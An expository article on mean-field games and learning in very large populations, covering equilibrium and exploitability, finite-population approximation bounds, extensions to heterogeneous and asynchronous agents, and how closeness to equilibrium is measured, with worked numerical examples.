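# Mean-field games and the benchmark environments for learning in very large populations

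## What a mean-field game assumes about a large population

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of strategic choice in a very large population of similar agents. Each agent pursues its own reward, which depends on how the rest of the population is distributed, such as how many cars are already on a road, how many people carry an infection, or how crowded a square is. The model tracks only the population's distribution over the possible situations, called the mean field, rather than individual opponents. It then considers how one typical agent, the representative player, should respond to the mean field. That player is too small to change the mean field, and its decision problem represents everyone's. Researchers have applied such games to pedestrian crowds, traffic, epidemics, energy production and finance, and over the past decade a branch of machine learning has developed around algorithms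 that learn to play them.

### The trouble with many agents

Such a drastic simplification is needed mostly because the number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Suppose an agent can stand in any of ten positions and has three possible moves. Two such agents have 100 joint positions and 9 joint moves. A hundred of them have 10¹⁰⁰ joint positions and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ joint moves. N agents with |S| states and |A| actions each have |S|ᴺ joint states and |A|ᴺ joint actions between them. When N is large, no computer can store a rule for every joint state, let alone learn one by trial and error. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, examines the standard classes of games and finds that only mean-field models require an amount of computation that does not depend on the size of the population.

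A common shortcut is to let each agent learn alone and treat the others as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is sound only while the others' behavior stays fixed. Once they are learning too, the problem each agent is trying to solve keeps changing.

If the agents are symmetric, meaning interchangeable, only the number of agents in each position matters. A hundred agents in ten positions then allow about 4 × 10¹² combinations of head-counts instead of 10¹⁰⁰ joint positions, which is still far too many for a table. The mean-field approach also makes the head-counts predictable, so agents don't have to plan for combinations that will not occur.

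### From one agent to infinitely many

Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, build the model up from the Markov decision process, the usual description of one agent acting over time. At step t the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, earns a reward rₜ(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability Pₜ(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that the current state holds everything about the past that bears on the future. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability πₜ(a | s) of each action in each state. The agent wants the policy with the highest expected total reward

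J(π) = E[ Σₜ rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the sum runs from step 0 to the last step T, and E averages over the luck in the moves and in the policy. With finitely many states, actions and steps, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, so a lone agent never needs to toss a coin.

Now put N such agents into the same world. Their empirical distribution at step t is a histogram of where they are:

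μₜᴺ(s) = (number of agents in state s at step t) / N.

In a symmetric N-player game, an agent in state s who takes action a earns rₜ(s, a, μₜᴺ) and moves to state s′ with probability Pₜ(s′ | s, a, μₜᴺ). The functions r and P are the same for every agent and take this histogram, μₜᴺ, as an input. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In principle, each policy may depend on the states of all N players, so the exponential growth remains.

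The randomness in the histogram disappears as N tends to infinity, because random differences between agents average out. If every agent independently picks a place with probability 0.7, the share of agents there has a standard deviation of about 0.14 among ten agents and less than 0.005 among ten thousand. Agents in a game react to one another, so the ordinary law of large numbers does not cover them. Under suitable conditions, however, a stronger result called propagation of chaos does, and the histogram converges to a deterministic sequence μ = (μ₀, μ₁, …, μ_T). An agent that can compute this sequence in advance does not need to observe the population, so its policy can depend only on the step and its own state.

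When everybody uses the same policy π, the mean field follows the forward equation:

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) Pₜ(s′ | s, a, μₜ).

The share of the population in state s′ at the next time step is the sum of all the flows into s′. Each flow is the share now in some state s, times the fraction of that group that takes action a, times the probability that this action leads from s to s′. μ^π denotes the sequence that π produces in this way.

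An epidemic model that Guo and Laurière use illustrates the equation. Agents are either susceptible or infected, and each chooses between keeping its distance and socialising. A susceptible agent who socialises becomes infected with probability w times the current infected share, and an infected agent recovers with a fixed probability. If w is 0.8, the recovery probability is 0.3, 20% of the population is infected and everyone socialises, the infection risk is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Newly infected agents then make up 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.128 of the population and those who stay infected make up 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the infected share at the next step is 0.268 and the infection risk rises to about 0.21. Transitions whose probabilities depend on the mean field in this way are called population-dependent. In many other models, including the simplest crowd models, the population affects only the rewards.

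In some games, such as one where traders' orders move a price, the mean field must include agents' actions as well as their states. The share of agents who are in state s and take action a is νₜ(s, a) = μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s), and ν replaces μ in the reward and the movement rule.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

Hold a mean field μ fixed, whatever its origin. The representative player now faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose rewards and movement rules happen to vary with time, and its expected total reward is

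J(π; μ) = E[ Σₜ rₜ(sₜ, aₜ, μₜ) ].

A best response to μ is any policy that maximizes this quantity. There may be several, and BR(μ) is the set of them.

A mean-field Nash equilibrium is a policy π that is a best response to the mean field it produces when everyone uses it:

π ∈ BR(μ^π).

The formula requires the policy to be optimal against the mean field, and the mean field to be the one that the policy generates. Either condition alone is easy to meet, because any mean field has some best response and any policy generates some mean field. The difficulty is finding a policy and a mean field that meet both conditions.

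For policies that fall short of equilibrium there is a natural measure of how far short they fall. The exploitability of π is

𝓔(π) = max over π′ of J(π′; μ^π) − J(π; μ^π),

the amount one agent could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else keeps the current policy. The same μ^π appears in both terms, because a single deviator leaves the population where it was. Exploitability is never negative, it is zero exactly at equilibrium, and its unit is the game's own reward. Computing it takes a best response and therefore a solved decision problem, which in large games can only be approximate.

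Two groups arrived at this construction at about the same time. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, took the name from statistical mechanics, where physicists replace the many forces on one particle with an average field. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, came from control engineering and wanted to reduce the information each agent needs. In an exact Nash equilibrium, each agent would have to know the states and parameters of all the others, which is impractical in a large network. Huang and colleagues called the consistency between individual strategies and the population's behavior the Nash certainty equivalence principle. Both groups worked in continuous time, with differential equations. Gomes and colleagues first studied the version with discrete time steps and finitely many states in 2010.

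Games with a continuum of players are older than either paper. Aumann studied markets with a continuum of traders in 1964, and in 1973 Schmeidler proved that equilibria exist in what he called non-atomic games, in which no single player can affect the aggregate outcome. Most of that work concerned static games, as Huang and colleagues note, although Jovanovic and Rosenthal studied dynamic ones in 1988. According to Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, the main difference between the two theories is how they represent the players. A mean-field game needs only one player and one distribution, while the older theory labels each player with a number between 0 and 1 and, once chance is involved, has to make mathematical sense of a continuum of separate random variables.

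### A game with two places

The smallest useful example has a single step and no movement. All agents choose between place A and place B at the same time. The reward at each place is a base value, 1 for A and 0.6 for B, minus the share of agents who choose it. If a share m chooses A, the reward is 1 − m at A and 0.6 − (1 − m) at B. The mean field is the pair of shares (m, 1 − m), and a policy is one number, the probability of choosing A. If every agent uses the probability 0.5, half the population chooses A.

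| Share at A (m) | A pays | B pays | Average reward | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

At equilibrium, the two places give the same reward. Setting 1 − m = 0.6 − (1 − m) gives m = 0.7 and a reward of 0.30 for everyone. At m = 0.5, an agent who follows the common policy receives 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30 on average, while one who always goes to A receives 0.50, so exploitability is 0.2. The average reward is 0.30 at both m = 0.5 and m = 0.7, so an observer cannot determine from reward alone whether a population has reached equilibrium.

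The example also shows why equilibria in these games tend to involve randomness, even though a lone agent never needs it. If everyone went to A, B would be the better place; if everyone went to B, the reward would be 1 at A and −0.4 at B. Only a policy that sends each agent to A with probability 0.7 reproduces the split that makes agents indifferent. Every policy, including the deterministic ones, is a best response to that split, so only the consistency condition singles out 0.7.

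Does an equilibrium always exist, and is there only one? Guo and Laurière prove that a game with finitely many states, actions and steps has at least one if its rewards and movement probabilities change continuously with the mean field. Uniqueness takes more. The standard sufficient condition comes from Lasry and Lions, and games that meet it are monotone: movement does not depend on the mean field, and for any two different mean fields ν and ν′, at every step,

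Σₛ,ₐ [ rₜ(s, a, ν) − rₜ(s, a, ν′) ] × [ ν(s, a) − ν′(s, a) ] < 0.

Roughly, the monotonicity condition requires that a place become less attractive as it fills. In the two-place game the sum is −2(m − m′)², so the condition holds and m = 0.7 is the only equilibrium. If players instead prefer company, so that the reward is m at A and 1 − m at B, there are three equilibria: everyone at A, everyone at B, and an even split. Guo and Laurière give a dynamic example in which members of a herd are safest from predators when they stay together, and each equally good gathering place has its own equilibrium. Even in a monotone game, only the mean field is guaranteed to be unique. Two equilibrium policies can still differ, for instance in what they prescribe for states that nobody reaches.

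### What selfish play costs

An equilibrium is stable against selfish deviation, and that is all it promises. The social optimum is the common policy with the highest average reward, the solution of

max over π of J(π; μ^π).

A selfish agent computing a best response varies its own policy while the mean field μ stays fixed, whereas a planner who sets the policy for everyone also changes μ. Finding the planner's optimal policy is called mean-field control.

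In the two-place game the average reward is m(1 − m) + (1 − m)(m − 0.4), which peaks at 0.32 when m = 0.6. At that point the reward is 0.40 at A and only 0.20 at B, so an agent at B would like to move. But for each unit of extra crowd at A, the 60% already there lose one unit of reward and the 40% at B gain one, a net loss of 0.2 that cancels the mover's gain. Selfish agents ignore this loss, which a planner would count, so 70% of the population ends up at A instead of 60%.

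The loss is small here, 0.30 against 0.32, but it can be much larger. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, which compares the social optimum with the worst equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán illustrates it with Pigou's road example. One road has a cost per driver of m, the share of drivers who use it, and the other always has a cost of 1. Selfish drivers all take the first road, at a cost of 1 each. A planner would split them evenly, for an average cost of 0.75, so the ratio is 4/3. Laurière and colleagues describe a mean-field prisoner's dilemma in which the loss is greater. A cooperator's payoff is three times the share of cooperators minus the share of defectors, and a defector's payoff is four times the share of cooperators. Defecting yields exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the others do, so in equilibrium everyone defects and receives 0, although universal cooperation would give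 everyone 3. An algorithm can therefore correctly find the equilibrium of such a game without making the population better off.

### Changing and settled populations

Multi-step games come in two main forms. In a finite-horizon game, the population starts from a known distribution μ₀ and the mean field changes over a fixed number of steps. Policies have to depend on time, even when the game's rules do not, because the same action in the same state can earn different rewards as the mean field changes. Modeling a crowd walking from an entrance to an exit requires this form. An equilibrium is a sequence of distributions together with a sequence of decision rules.

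A stationary game drops the beginning and the end. The mean field has settled to a constant μ that reproduces itself under the policy:

μ(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ μ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μ).

In a stationary mean-field game, individuals keep moving between states, but the share of the population in each state stays the same. Rewards continue forever, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ to keep the total finite. Players need only one rule per state, which doesn't change over time, so there is much less to store and learn. The drawback is that the starting distribution has to be found as part of the equilibrium. A stationary equilibrium also describes only how a population behaves once it has settled, not how it got there or whether it would. Laurière and colleagues list further variants, including one that averages rewards over an endless run and one that summarises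 the population's whole path in a single discounted distribution.

### The assumptions and what they exclude

The mean-field approach depends on a few assumptions about the population, and each one excludes situations that matter in ordinary multi-agent research.

A mean-field game assumes that the agents are identical. They share the same states, actions, movement rules and rewards, and they all end up with the same policy. Buyers and sellers do not fit this assumption, nor do predators and prey. It is the easiest assumption to relax. In 2006, Huang and colleagues allowed a finite number of agent classes, each with its own distribution, and later work on several populations does the same. Each class must still be very large.

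The agents are also anonymous, meaning that swapping any two of them changes nothing for any other agent. The model therefore has no friends, neighbours, team-mates or reputations. In the epidemic model above, a susceptible agent's risk depends on the infected share of the whole population, whereas a real person's risk depends mostly on a few contacts. Extensions to network games partly relax this anonymity by letting agents weigh some others more heavily.

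A stronger assumption is that other agents matter only through their distribution. Competition for a single parking space breaks this assumption even if the drivers are interchangeable, because the outcome depends on whether one particular car arrives first, which no share of an infinite population can describe. A collision between two vehicles breaks it for the same reason. Encounters between random pairs do fit, as long as only their average result enters the reward. The basic model also assumes that the randomness affecting different agents is independent. A shock that hits everyone at once, such as a storm or a market crash, is called common noise and makes the mean field itself random. Agents can then no longer predict the distribution, so a policy that depends only on an agent's own state is generally inadequate, and better policies also take the current distribution as an input.

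Full rationality is the assumption with the least support from observation. Each agent maximises its expected reward exactly, given a correct forecast of what everyone else will do. Laurière and colleagues describe the agents as "rational in the same way". Habit, short planning horizons, mistaken forecasts and concern for others' welfare are outside the model unless the modeller writes them into the reward. Lasry and Lions gave their players limited information, but what the players know about the population as a whole is enough for an optimal choice. The equilibrium policy does not take the population's current distribution as an input, so it is optimal only when the population behaves as the equilibrium predicts. If the population starts from a different distribution, or some of its members err, the policy does not adjust.

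Last, mean-field games assume that each individual has a negligible effect on the population. Guo and Laurière compare the agents to households in a large economy, which take wages and interest rates as fixed although each household moves them a little. A dominant firm, a central bank or a government that sets the rules cannot be a member of such a population. Models with one major player and many minor ones, or with a leader who moves before the rest respond, treat that player separately. The assumption also rules out threats, because if one agent breaks an agreement, the mean field does not change, and a policy based on the mean field cannot punish that agent. In real populations the assumption is always slightly false, but under suitable conditions the error shrinks as the population grows. When one agent in the two-place game changes place, m shifts by a tenth if there are ten agents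 and by a millionth if there are a million, and the payoffs that made the move attractive shift with it.

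## How well the infinite population stands in for a finite one

Real populations are finite, so a mean-field equilibrium is useful only if it still works when N players adopt it. The usual test is to give all N players the equilibrium policy and measure its exploitability in the N-player game, where the histogram of states is random and includes the deviating player. If no player can gain more than ε by deviating, the players are in an ε-Nash equilibrium of that game.

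### What one player could gain

In the two-place game the gain has an exact value. Suppose N players each go to A with probability 0.7. A player who always goes to A finds, on average, 70% of the other N − 1 players there, and adds its own weight. The expected share at A is then 0.7 + 0.3/N, and the player earns 0.3 − 0.3/N. A player who always goes to B earns 0.3 − 0.7/N. One who keeps to the common policy gets the weighted average of the two, 0.3 − 0.42/N. Switching to A therefore gains

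(0.3 − 0.3/N) − (0.3 − 0.42/N) = 0.12/N,

which is 0.012 with ten players and 0.00012 with a thousand. The gain exists because each player adds to the crowd at its own place, an effect that the mean-field policy treats as zero. If ten players want an exact equilibrium in which they all use the same policy, they have to go to A with probability 0.722 instead of 0.7.

The ten-player game also has equilibria very different from the mean-field one. If seven particular players always go to A and the other three always go to B, everyone earns 0.30 and anyone who moves gets 0.20. When all ten follow the common mean-field policy, the average is only 0.258, because their random choices often produce a different split. A small deviation gain thus shows that the mean-field policy is nearly an equilibrium of the finite game, but it does not rule out other equilibria, including better ones.

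The gain shrinks as fast as 1/N here because each payoff is a linear function of the share, so random deviations above and below the expected share cancel on average. Suppose A's payoff also included a bonus equal to the distance between the actual share at A and 0.7. In an infinite population the bonus is zero at m = 0.7, so the equilibrium doesn't change. With N players, the share misses 0.7 by about 0.37/√N on average, so A's average payoff is higher than B's by that amount. Switching to A now gains about 0.11/√N. With a hundred players that is 0.011, roughly ten times the gain in the original game. A general theorem has to cover payoffs with kinks like this one, so the standard rate is 1/√N.

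### Where the 1/√N comes from

The proof is short when the population affects rewards but not movement. The version here simplifies an argument from *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024), which covers a wider class of games. The game has H steps, and the distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their shares in each state. The proof assumes that rewards are Lipschitz, meaning that if the mean field moves by a distance d, no reward changes by more than K times d, for some fixed K. A deviating player may choose any policy that depends on the step and its own state.

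No player's movement depends on the others, so at every step the states of the N players are independent draws from the mean field. The share of players in any one state has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√N), and the expected distance between the histogram of players' states and the mean field is at most |S|/(2√N), where |S| is the number of states. Neither bound grows over time, because the players stay independent.

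When everyone uses the equilibrium policy, a player's expected total reward over H steps differs between the finite and infinite games by at most HK|S|/(2√N). The player's own path has the same probabilities in both games, so the rewards differ only because the crowd's distribution does. The same argument applies to a player who deviates, except that its change of policy can shift the histogram by a further 2/N, since one player in N may be in a different state.

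In the infinite game the deviator gains nothing, by the definition of equilibrium. In the finite game its gain is therefore at most the sum of the two errors,

HK ( |S|/√N + 2/N ).

The population has to quadruple for this limit to halve. The limit is also loose. For the two-place game with ten players, it is 0.42, while the true gain is 0.012.

### When the population affects movement

Agents are no longer independent once their movement depends on the mean field. If a few extra people catch an infection by chance, everyone else's risk rises, so the error carries over into the next step. Assuming little more than continuity, Saldi, Başar and Raginsky showed in 2018 that the gain from deviating still vanishes as N grows, but not how fast. The speed matters because cities and markets have only thousands or millions of participants.

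Yardim and colleagues find that the speed depends on the Lipschitz constant L of the forward equation. If two populations follow the same policy and differ by a distance d now, they differ by at most Ld one step later. Each step thus multiplies the existing error by up to L and adds fresh sampling noise of order 1/√N. After h steps the expected error is at most of order

(1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ) / √N.

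The error affects the rewards and also the deviator's own path. Taking both into account, Yardim and colleagues prove that exploitability in the N-player game is at most of order

H² (1 − Lᴴ) / ((1 − L) √N),

or H³/√N when L is exactly 1. If L is below 1, disturbances die out and the limit grows only like H². If L is above 1, the term Lᴴ takes over. With L = 2, every additional step roughly doubles the limit, and the population has to quadruple to make up for it.

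The true error can be far smaller than this, because L is the largest factor by which an error can grow in any step. In the epidemic model of the previous section, with everyone socialising, a small error in the infected share grows by a factor of 1.5 per step when almost nobody is infected. The error halves at each step near 62.5% infected, where the epidemic settles. The theorem applies the factor 1.5 at every step, which allows the error to grow more than 600-million-fold over 50 steps, although the actual error would mostly fade.

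For stationary games, Yardim and colleagues obtain a bound of order (1 − γ)⁻³/√N, which holds only if L is at most 1 for every policy. The cube makes this bound weak for patient players. At γ = 0.99 with one million agents, (1 − γ)⁻³/√N is 1,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no player can earn more than 100 in total, so a bound of that size is uninformative. Reducing (1 − γ)⁻³/√N to 1 takes a trillion agents at γ = 0.99 and a million at γ = 0.9.

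### A game in which a million agents are too few

A better proof cannot remove the exponential growth in general. Yardim and colleagues show this with a game that has six states and two actions, in which the mean-field policy does badly unless the population is enormous. The game's rewards and transition probabilities are continuous, and its equilibrium is unique.

At every even step, each agent is at one of two places, Left or Right, and chooses action A or B. The other four states merely record, for one step, which place the agent was in and what it chose. Then everyone moves again. Whatever it has done, an agent goes to Left with a probability that depends on the share x of the population that has just been there:

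ω(x) = 1/2 + 8 (x − 1/2), cut off at 0 and 1.

In the infinite population, exactly half the agents start at each place, so x and ω(x) are both 1/2 and the even split lasts forever. A finite population starts slightly off balance. If ten thousand agents each pick a side at random, they typically miss an even split by half a percentage point. If 50.5% of them are at Left, each agent next goes to Left with probability 0.54, and about 54% end up there. That probability rises to 0.82 at the following step and to 1 at the step after that. From then on the whole population stays in one place, because ω(1) = 1 and ω(0) = 0.

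This collapse reduces the agents' rewards. Agents earn rewards only at odd steps. Action A gives the share of the population at the agent's own place, divided by the larger of the two shares, and B gives the share at the other place, divided by the same number. With an even split, both actions give 1. A small extra term favours whichever action fewer agents at that place have chosen, so the only equilibrium is to choose between A and B with equal probability. Another small term settles what agents do at odd steps. Once everyone is in one place, however, A gives 1 and B gives 0. An agent who always chooses A then earns 1 every two steps for the rest of the game, without observing the population, while agents who keep choosing at random average 1/2.

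The time it takes for the imbalance in a population of N agents to reach full size grows only with the logarithm of N. The initial imbalance is of order 1/√N, and the proof shows that it has a fair chance of growing at least fivefold in every two-step round. With a million agents, it starts at about one part in a thousand and takes four or five rounds to reach full size. With a trillion, it takes about nine. This is why the theorem states that, over H steps, either N is at least of order 2ᴴ or exploitability is at least of order H. 2ᴴ is about a million for 20 steps and a trillion for 40.

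These figures show how the requirement grows, but not the point at which the approximation starts to fail, because the theorem does not specify its constants. The proof does, and its constants imply that with a million agents, the expected wait until everyone is in one place is at most about 28 rounds. If the small extra terms are negligible, always choosing A then gains at least about 220 over 1,000 steps, in a game where a player can earn at most about 500. For games of fewer than about 115 steps, the same calculation does not guarantee any gain.

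The construction works only when transitions depend on the population. If agents went to Left with a fixed probability of 1/2, a surplus at Left would not affect the next split, and the imbalance would stay at order 1/√N. More generally, when movement probabilities are fixed, the forward equation multiplies the distribution by a matrix of probabilities, which cannot push two distributions further apart, so L is at most 1. Crowd models in which congestion affects only the rewards therefore avoid this failure. Models of infection or physical congestion may not, depending on whether a small disturbance of the equilibrium crowd grows or fades.

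The failure also doesn't mean that the finite game is hard. Yardim and colleagues note that a different policy, the same at every step, has an average exploitability per step of at most order (log N)/H, which becomes small in a long game. That policy is probably to always choose A, which is best once the crowd has gathered. The finite population spends most of its time in that state, but the infinite one never reaches it.

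A stationary version of the game reverses the movement, so that a surplus at Left sends most agents to Right. Otherwise "everyone at Left" would itself be a settled population. With the reversal, the even split is the only one, and a finite population swings from side to side ever more widely. For every N and every γ above 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, Yardim and colleagues find an exploitability of at least order

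N^(−log₂(1/γ)).

In this version the imbalance roughly doubles every two steps, so it needs log₂ N steps to grow from 1/√N to full size. Rewards that far ahead carry the weight γ^(log₂ N), which equals the factor in the formula. With a million agents and γ = 0.99, the growth takes about 20 steps and the factor is about 0.82, compared with 0.001 for the usual 1/√N. Reducing the factor to 0.1 would take about 10⁶⁹ agents. The factor multiplies a constant that the theorem does not specify, so 0.82 is not the gain, but the factor's slow decline shows that extra agents hardly help when players are patient. At γ = 0.9, the factor for a million agents is already 0.12.

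### Agents who differ, and agents who wait

All these results assume identical agents. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, bound the error from sorting differing agents into K groups, each with its own mean field. In one example, firms make the same product but have different costs for labour, raw material and storage. Cont and Hu group firms with similar costs, replace each firm's costs with its group's average, solve the game with K mean fields, and assign each real firm its group's policy. If the group policies are an exact equilibrium of the simplified game, the average gain from deviating in the real game is at most the sum of two errors, one from the finite size of the groups and one from the differences between players within a group.

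Using more groups reduces the differences within each group but leaves fewer players in each. When players matter only through the overall distribution, and there are finitely many states and actions, the finite-size error for N players in K groups is of order √(K/N). If costs are spread evenly over a range, the heterogeneity error, which comes from differences within a group, shrinks like 1/K. With both constants set to 1, dividing a million firms into 100 groups would make each error about 0.01, while a single group would have a finite-size error of 0.001 but a heterogeneity error of 1. Cont and Hu formulate the choice of groups as an optimization problem, which for large populations comes close to K-means clustering, a standard method of sorting data points into compact groups.

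The result has two limits. First, it concerns the average gain, so a few unusual players may still have a strong reason to deviate. If one player in a thousand could gain 10, that would add only 0.01 to the average. Second, when states and actions are continuous and have d ≥ 3 dimensions in total, the finite-size error falls only as N^(−1/d). In three dimensions, a million players in one group give an error of order 0.01 instead of 0.001.

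Groups don't help much if what differs is whom each agent meets. Graphon games handle unequal links by giving every agent a label x between 0 and 1 and describing the network by a function W(x, y), the graphon, which is the strength of the link between agents x and y. Agent x then responds to its own weighted neighbourhood,

zˣ = ∫ W(x, y) μʸ dy,

where μʸ is the state distribution of agents with label y. If W is constant on blocks, agents in the same block face the same neighbourhood, and the model becomes a game with several populations. Cont and Hu stress a difference in method: a graphon modeller starts from a known pattern of links and divides it up, while they start from the players and look for the best division.

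The accuracy of the approximation depends on how many neighbours each agent has, as well as on N. Graphons suit dense networks, where the number of links per agent grows in proportion to the population. If a person has 25 equally important contacts, the infected share among them can vary by chance with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, whether the city has ten thousand inhabitants or ten million. In 2024, Fabian, Cui and Koeppl proposed a model for sparser networks based on a related limit called a graphex.

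A major player causes an error that no increase in N can remove. Suppose that one agent in the two-place game counts for 20% of the crowd and the rest are individually negligible. If everyone, including the large agent, goes to A with probability 0.7, the large agent can gain 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.024 by always going to A, however many small agents there are. A small agent who sees the large one move first can gain more, because the rewards are 0.24 at A and 0.36 at B when the large agent is at A, but 0.44 at A and 0.16 at B when it is at B. Major-minor models therefore let the small agents' policies depend on the large agent's state. The mean field becomes random, as it does under common noise, because it follows the large agent's random moves. Cui and colleagues developed a version of these models for reinforcement learning in 2024.

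Yang (2026) points out in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* that these extensions still assume every agent acts at every step. But drivers, traders and computing jobs act at different times. Some earlier learning methods summarised the population by its average action, which has no meaning when some agents aren't acting. The distribution over states remains meaningful because an idle agent still has a state.

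Yang lets B of the N agents act at each step while the others follow a passive rule, such as staying where they are. The forward equation becomes a mixture, with weight B/N on active movement and 1 − B/N on passive movement. An error in the population then grows or shrinks at each step by at most the factor

α = (B/N)(ρ + λ) + (1 − B/N)(ρ₀ + λ₀).

Here ρ is the largest fraction of the difference between two agents in different states that can remain after one active step, and λ measures how strongly active movement responds to the mean field. ρ₀ and λ₀ are the same quantities for idle agents. The factor α has the same role as L above. Yang proves that if α is below 1, exploitability is at most C/√N.

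Yang also states that C does not depend on B, but this claim is stronger than the proof supports. The constant in the proof contains 1/(1 − α), and α depends on B/N. With a thousand agents, ρ + λ = 0.6, and idle agents that stay put (ρ₀ = 1 and λ₀ = 0), 1/(1 − α) is 2.5 if everyone acts, 5 if half do, and 2,500 if only one does. Dividing by √1000 ≈ 32 is far from enough to offset that last value. Using the number of steps in place of 1/(1 − α) would remove B from the constant, but when agents act one at a time, the game needs many more steps before everyone has had a turn.

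The real error is probably much smaller than the proof's bound, because the proof allows for sampling noise from all N agents at every step, while agents who stay put add no randomness. In Yang's simulations of a game in which agents choose resources one at a time, the distance between the predicted and actual distributions fell from 0.019 with 50 agents to 0.003 with 2,000, about the sixfold drop that a 1/√N rate implies.

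## How closeness to equilibrium is measured

Algorithms for mean-field games usually don't reach an exact equilibrium, so researchers need to measure how close a policy is to one. Most now use exploitability, which is how much one agent could gain by changing its policy while all the others keep theirs. Perrin, Perolat and colleagues argued for this measure in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (2020), when numerical work typically measured distances between distributions or value functions. They hoped it would become a standard score, as accuracy is in supervised learning.

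### Computing exploitability

In a finite-horizon game with known rules, the computation starts by running the forward equation under the policy π, which gives the mean field μ^π. With this mean field frozen, the representative player faces an ordinary decision problem, and backward induction solves it from the last step to the first:

Q_T(s, a) = r_T(s, a, μ_T),

Qₜ(s, a) = rₜ(s, a, μₜ) + Σₛ′ Pₜ(s′ | s, a, μₜ) × max over a′ of Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′).

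Qₜ(s, a) is the highest total reward an agent can expect from step t onward if it takes action a in state s. A best response always takes an action with the highest Q. Its expected total reward is the highest Q₀ in each starting state, averaged over the starting distribution. Replacing the maximum in the recursion for Q with an average over π's own actions gives the expected total reward of π. The exploitability of π is the best response's total minus π's total.

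In a version of the two-place game with three steps, 0, 1 and 2, every agent starts at A. After steps 0 and 1, each agent can stay or move to the other place, and moving reduces its reward by 0.1. All agents follow the same policy, which is to move with probability 0.5. At step 0, the reward at A is 0 because the whole population is there. At steps 1 and 2, the population is evenly split, so the reward is 0.5 at A and 0.1 at B.

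Working backwards gives the best response. At step 1, an agent at A should stay, for a total of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and an agent at B should move, for 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.5. At step 0, staying is worth 1.0 and moving is worth −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, so a best response earns 1.0. The common policy earns 0.3 on average at each of the last two steps and loses 0.1 to moves, which leaves 0.5. Exploitability is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

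The frozen mean field has to be the one the policy generates. Some algorithms also store an average of earlier mean fields, but Guo and Laurière point out that a policy recovered from such an average may not reproduce it.

Exploitability is also an average over starting states. Perrin and colleagues prefer this to an earlier version that considered every possible starting state, because that version gives too much weight to states that hardly ever occur. With the average, however, a policy can have zero exploitability even if it prescribes absurd actions in states that nobody reaches, which matters if a real population starts from different states.

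### Comparing values from different games

Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the agents' incentives unchanged but makes exploitability 100 times larger. Perrin and colleagues therefore call its absolute value "not meaningful" and recommend comparing it with a reference point. For example, in Guo and Laurière's simulations of a crowd in a concert room, the best method tested reached an exploitability of about 0.008 with a congestion weight of 1 and no random movement. With a weight of 10, the best result was about 0.53. The larger weight also changes the size of the rewards, so these figures don't show that the second policy is 70 times further from equilibrium.

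An exploitability value can be meaningful on its own when rewards have a natural unit. If rewards in a traffic game are measured in minutes, an exploitability of 0.5 means that a driver could save half a minute on average.

Researchers commonly normalise exploitability by dividing it by the exploitability of the initial policy, as Guo and Laurière do in their epidemic example. The result then depends on where the algorithm started, as Perrin and colleagues warn. Suppose an algorithm ends with 69% of the population at A in the original two-place game, where exploitability is 0.0062. If it started with 60% at A, the normalised value is 0.0062/0.08 ≈ 0.08. If it started with everyone at A, which is a worse policy, the normalised value is 0.0062/0.6 ≈ 0.01, almost eight times lower for the same final policy.

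If the gain is divided by the policy's own average reward instead, adding a constant to every reward changes the score without changing anyone's incentives. With an even split in the two-place game, an agent can gain 0.2 on top of 0.30, or 67%. Adding 10 to every reward reduces this to 2%. Dividing by the range of possible rewards avoids this problem, but the range may depend on outcomes that never occur. Many crowd games include the reward −log μ(s), which grows without limit as a place empties. Guo and Laurière add about 10⁻²⁵ inside the logarithm, which caps this term at about 58. A different constant there would change the range, and therefore the normalised score, even if no place ever came close to being empty.

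### When the exact value is out of reach

Backward induction requires a model of the game. In *Bench-MFG*, Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, as ways of learning best responses from experience, but still used the model to compute exploitability. Outside a benchmark, the model may be unknown, or there may be too many states to list. Common noise adds another difficulty. If one of two shocks hits the population at each of 30 steps, there are about a billion possible sequences, each with its own mean field.

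The usual substitute is to search for a good deviation and measure its gain. No deviation gains more than a best response, so the true exploitability is at least as large as the measured gain. A weak search therefore makes a policy look closer to equilibrium than it is. Laurière and colleagues describe the search that needs the least computation, which tries only policies from earlier iterations of the algorithm. With an even split in the two-place game, exploitability is 0.2. If the earlier policies went to A with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, they earn 0.22 and 0.26, less than the current policy's 0.30, so the search finds no gain.

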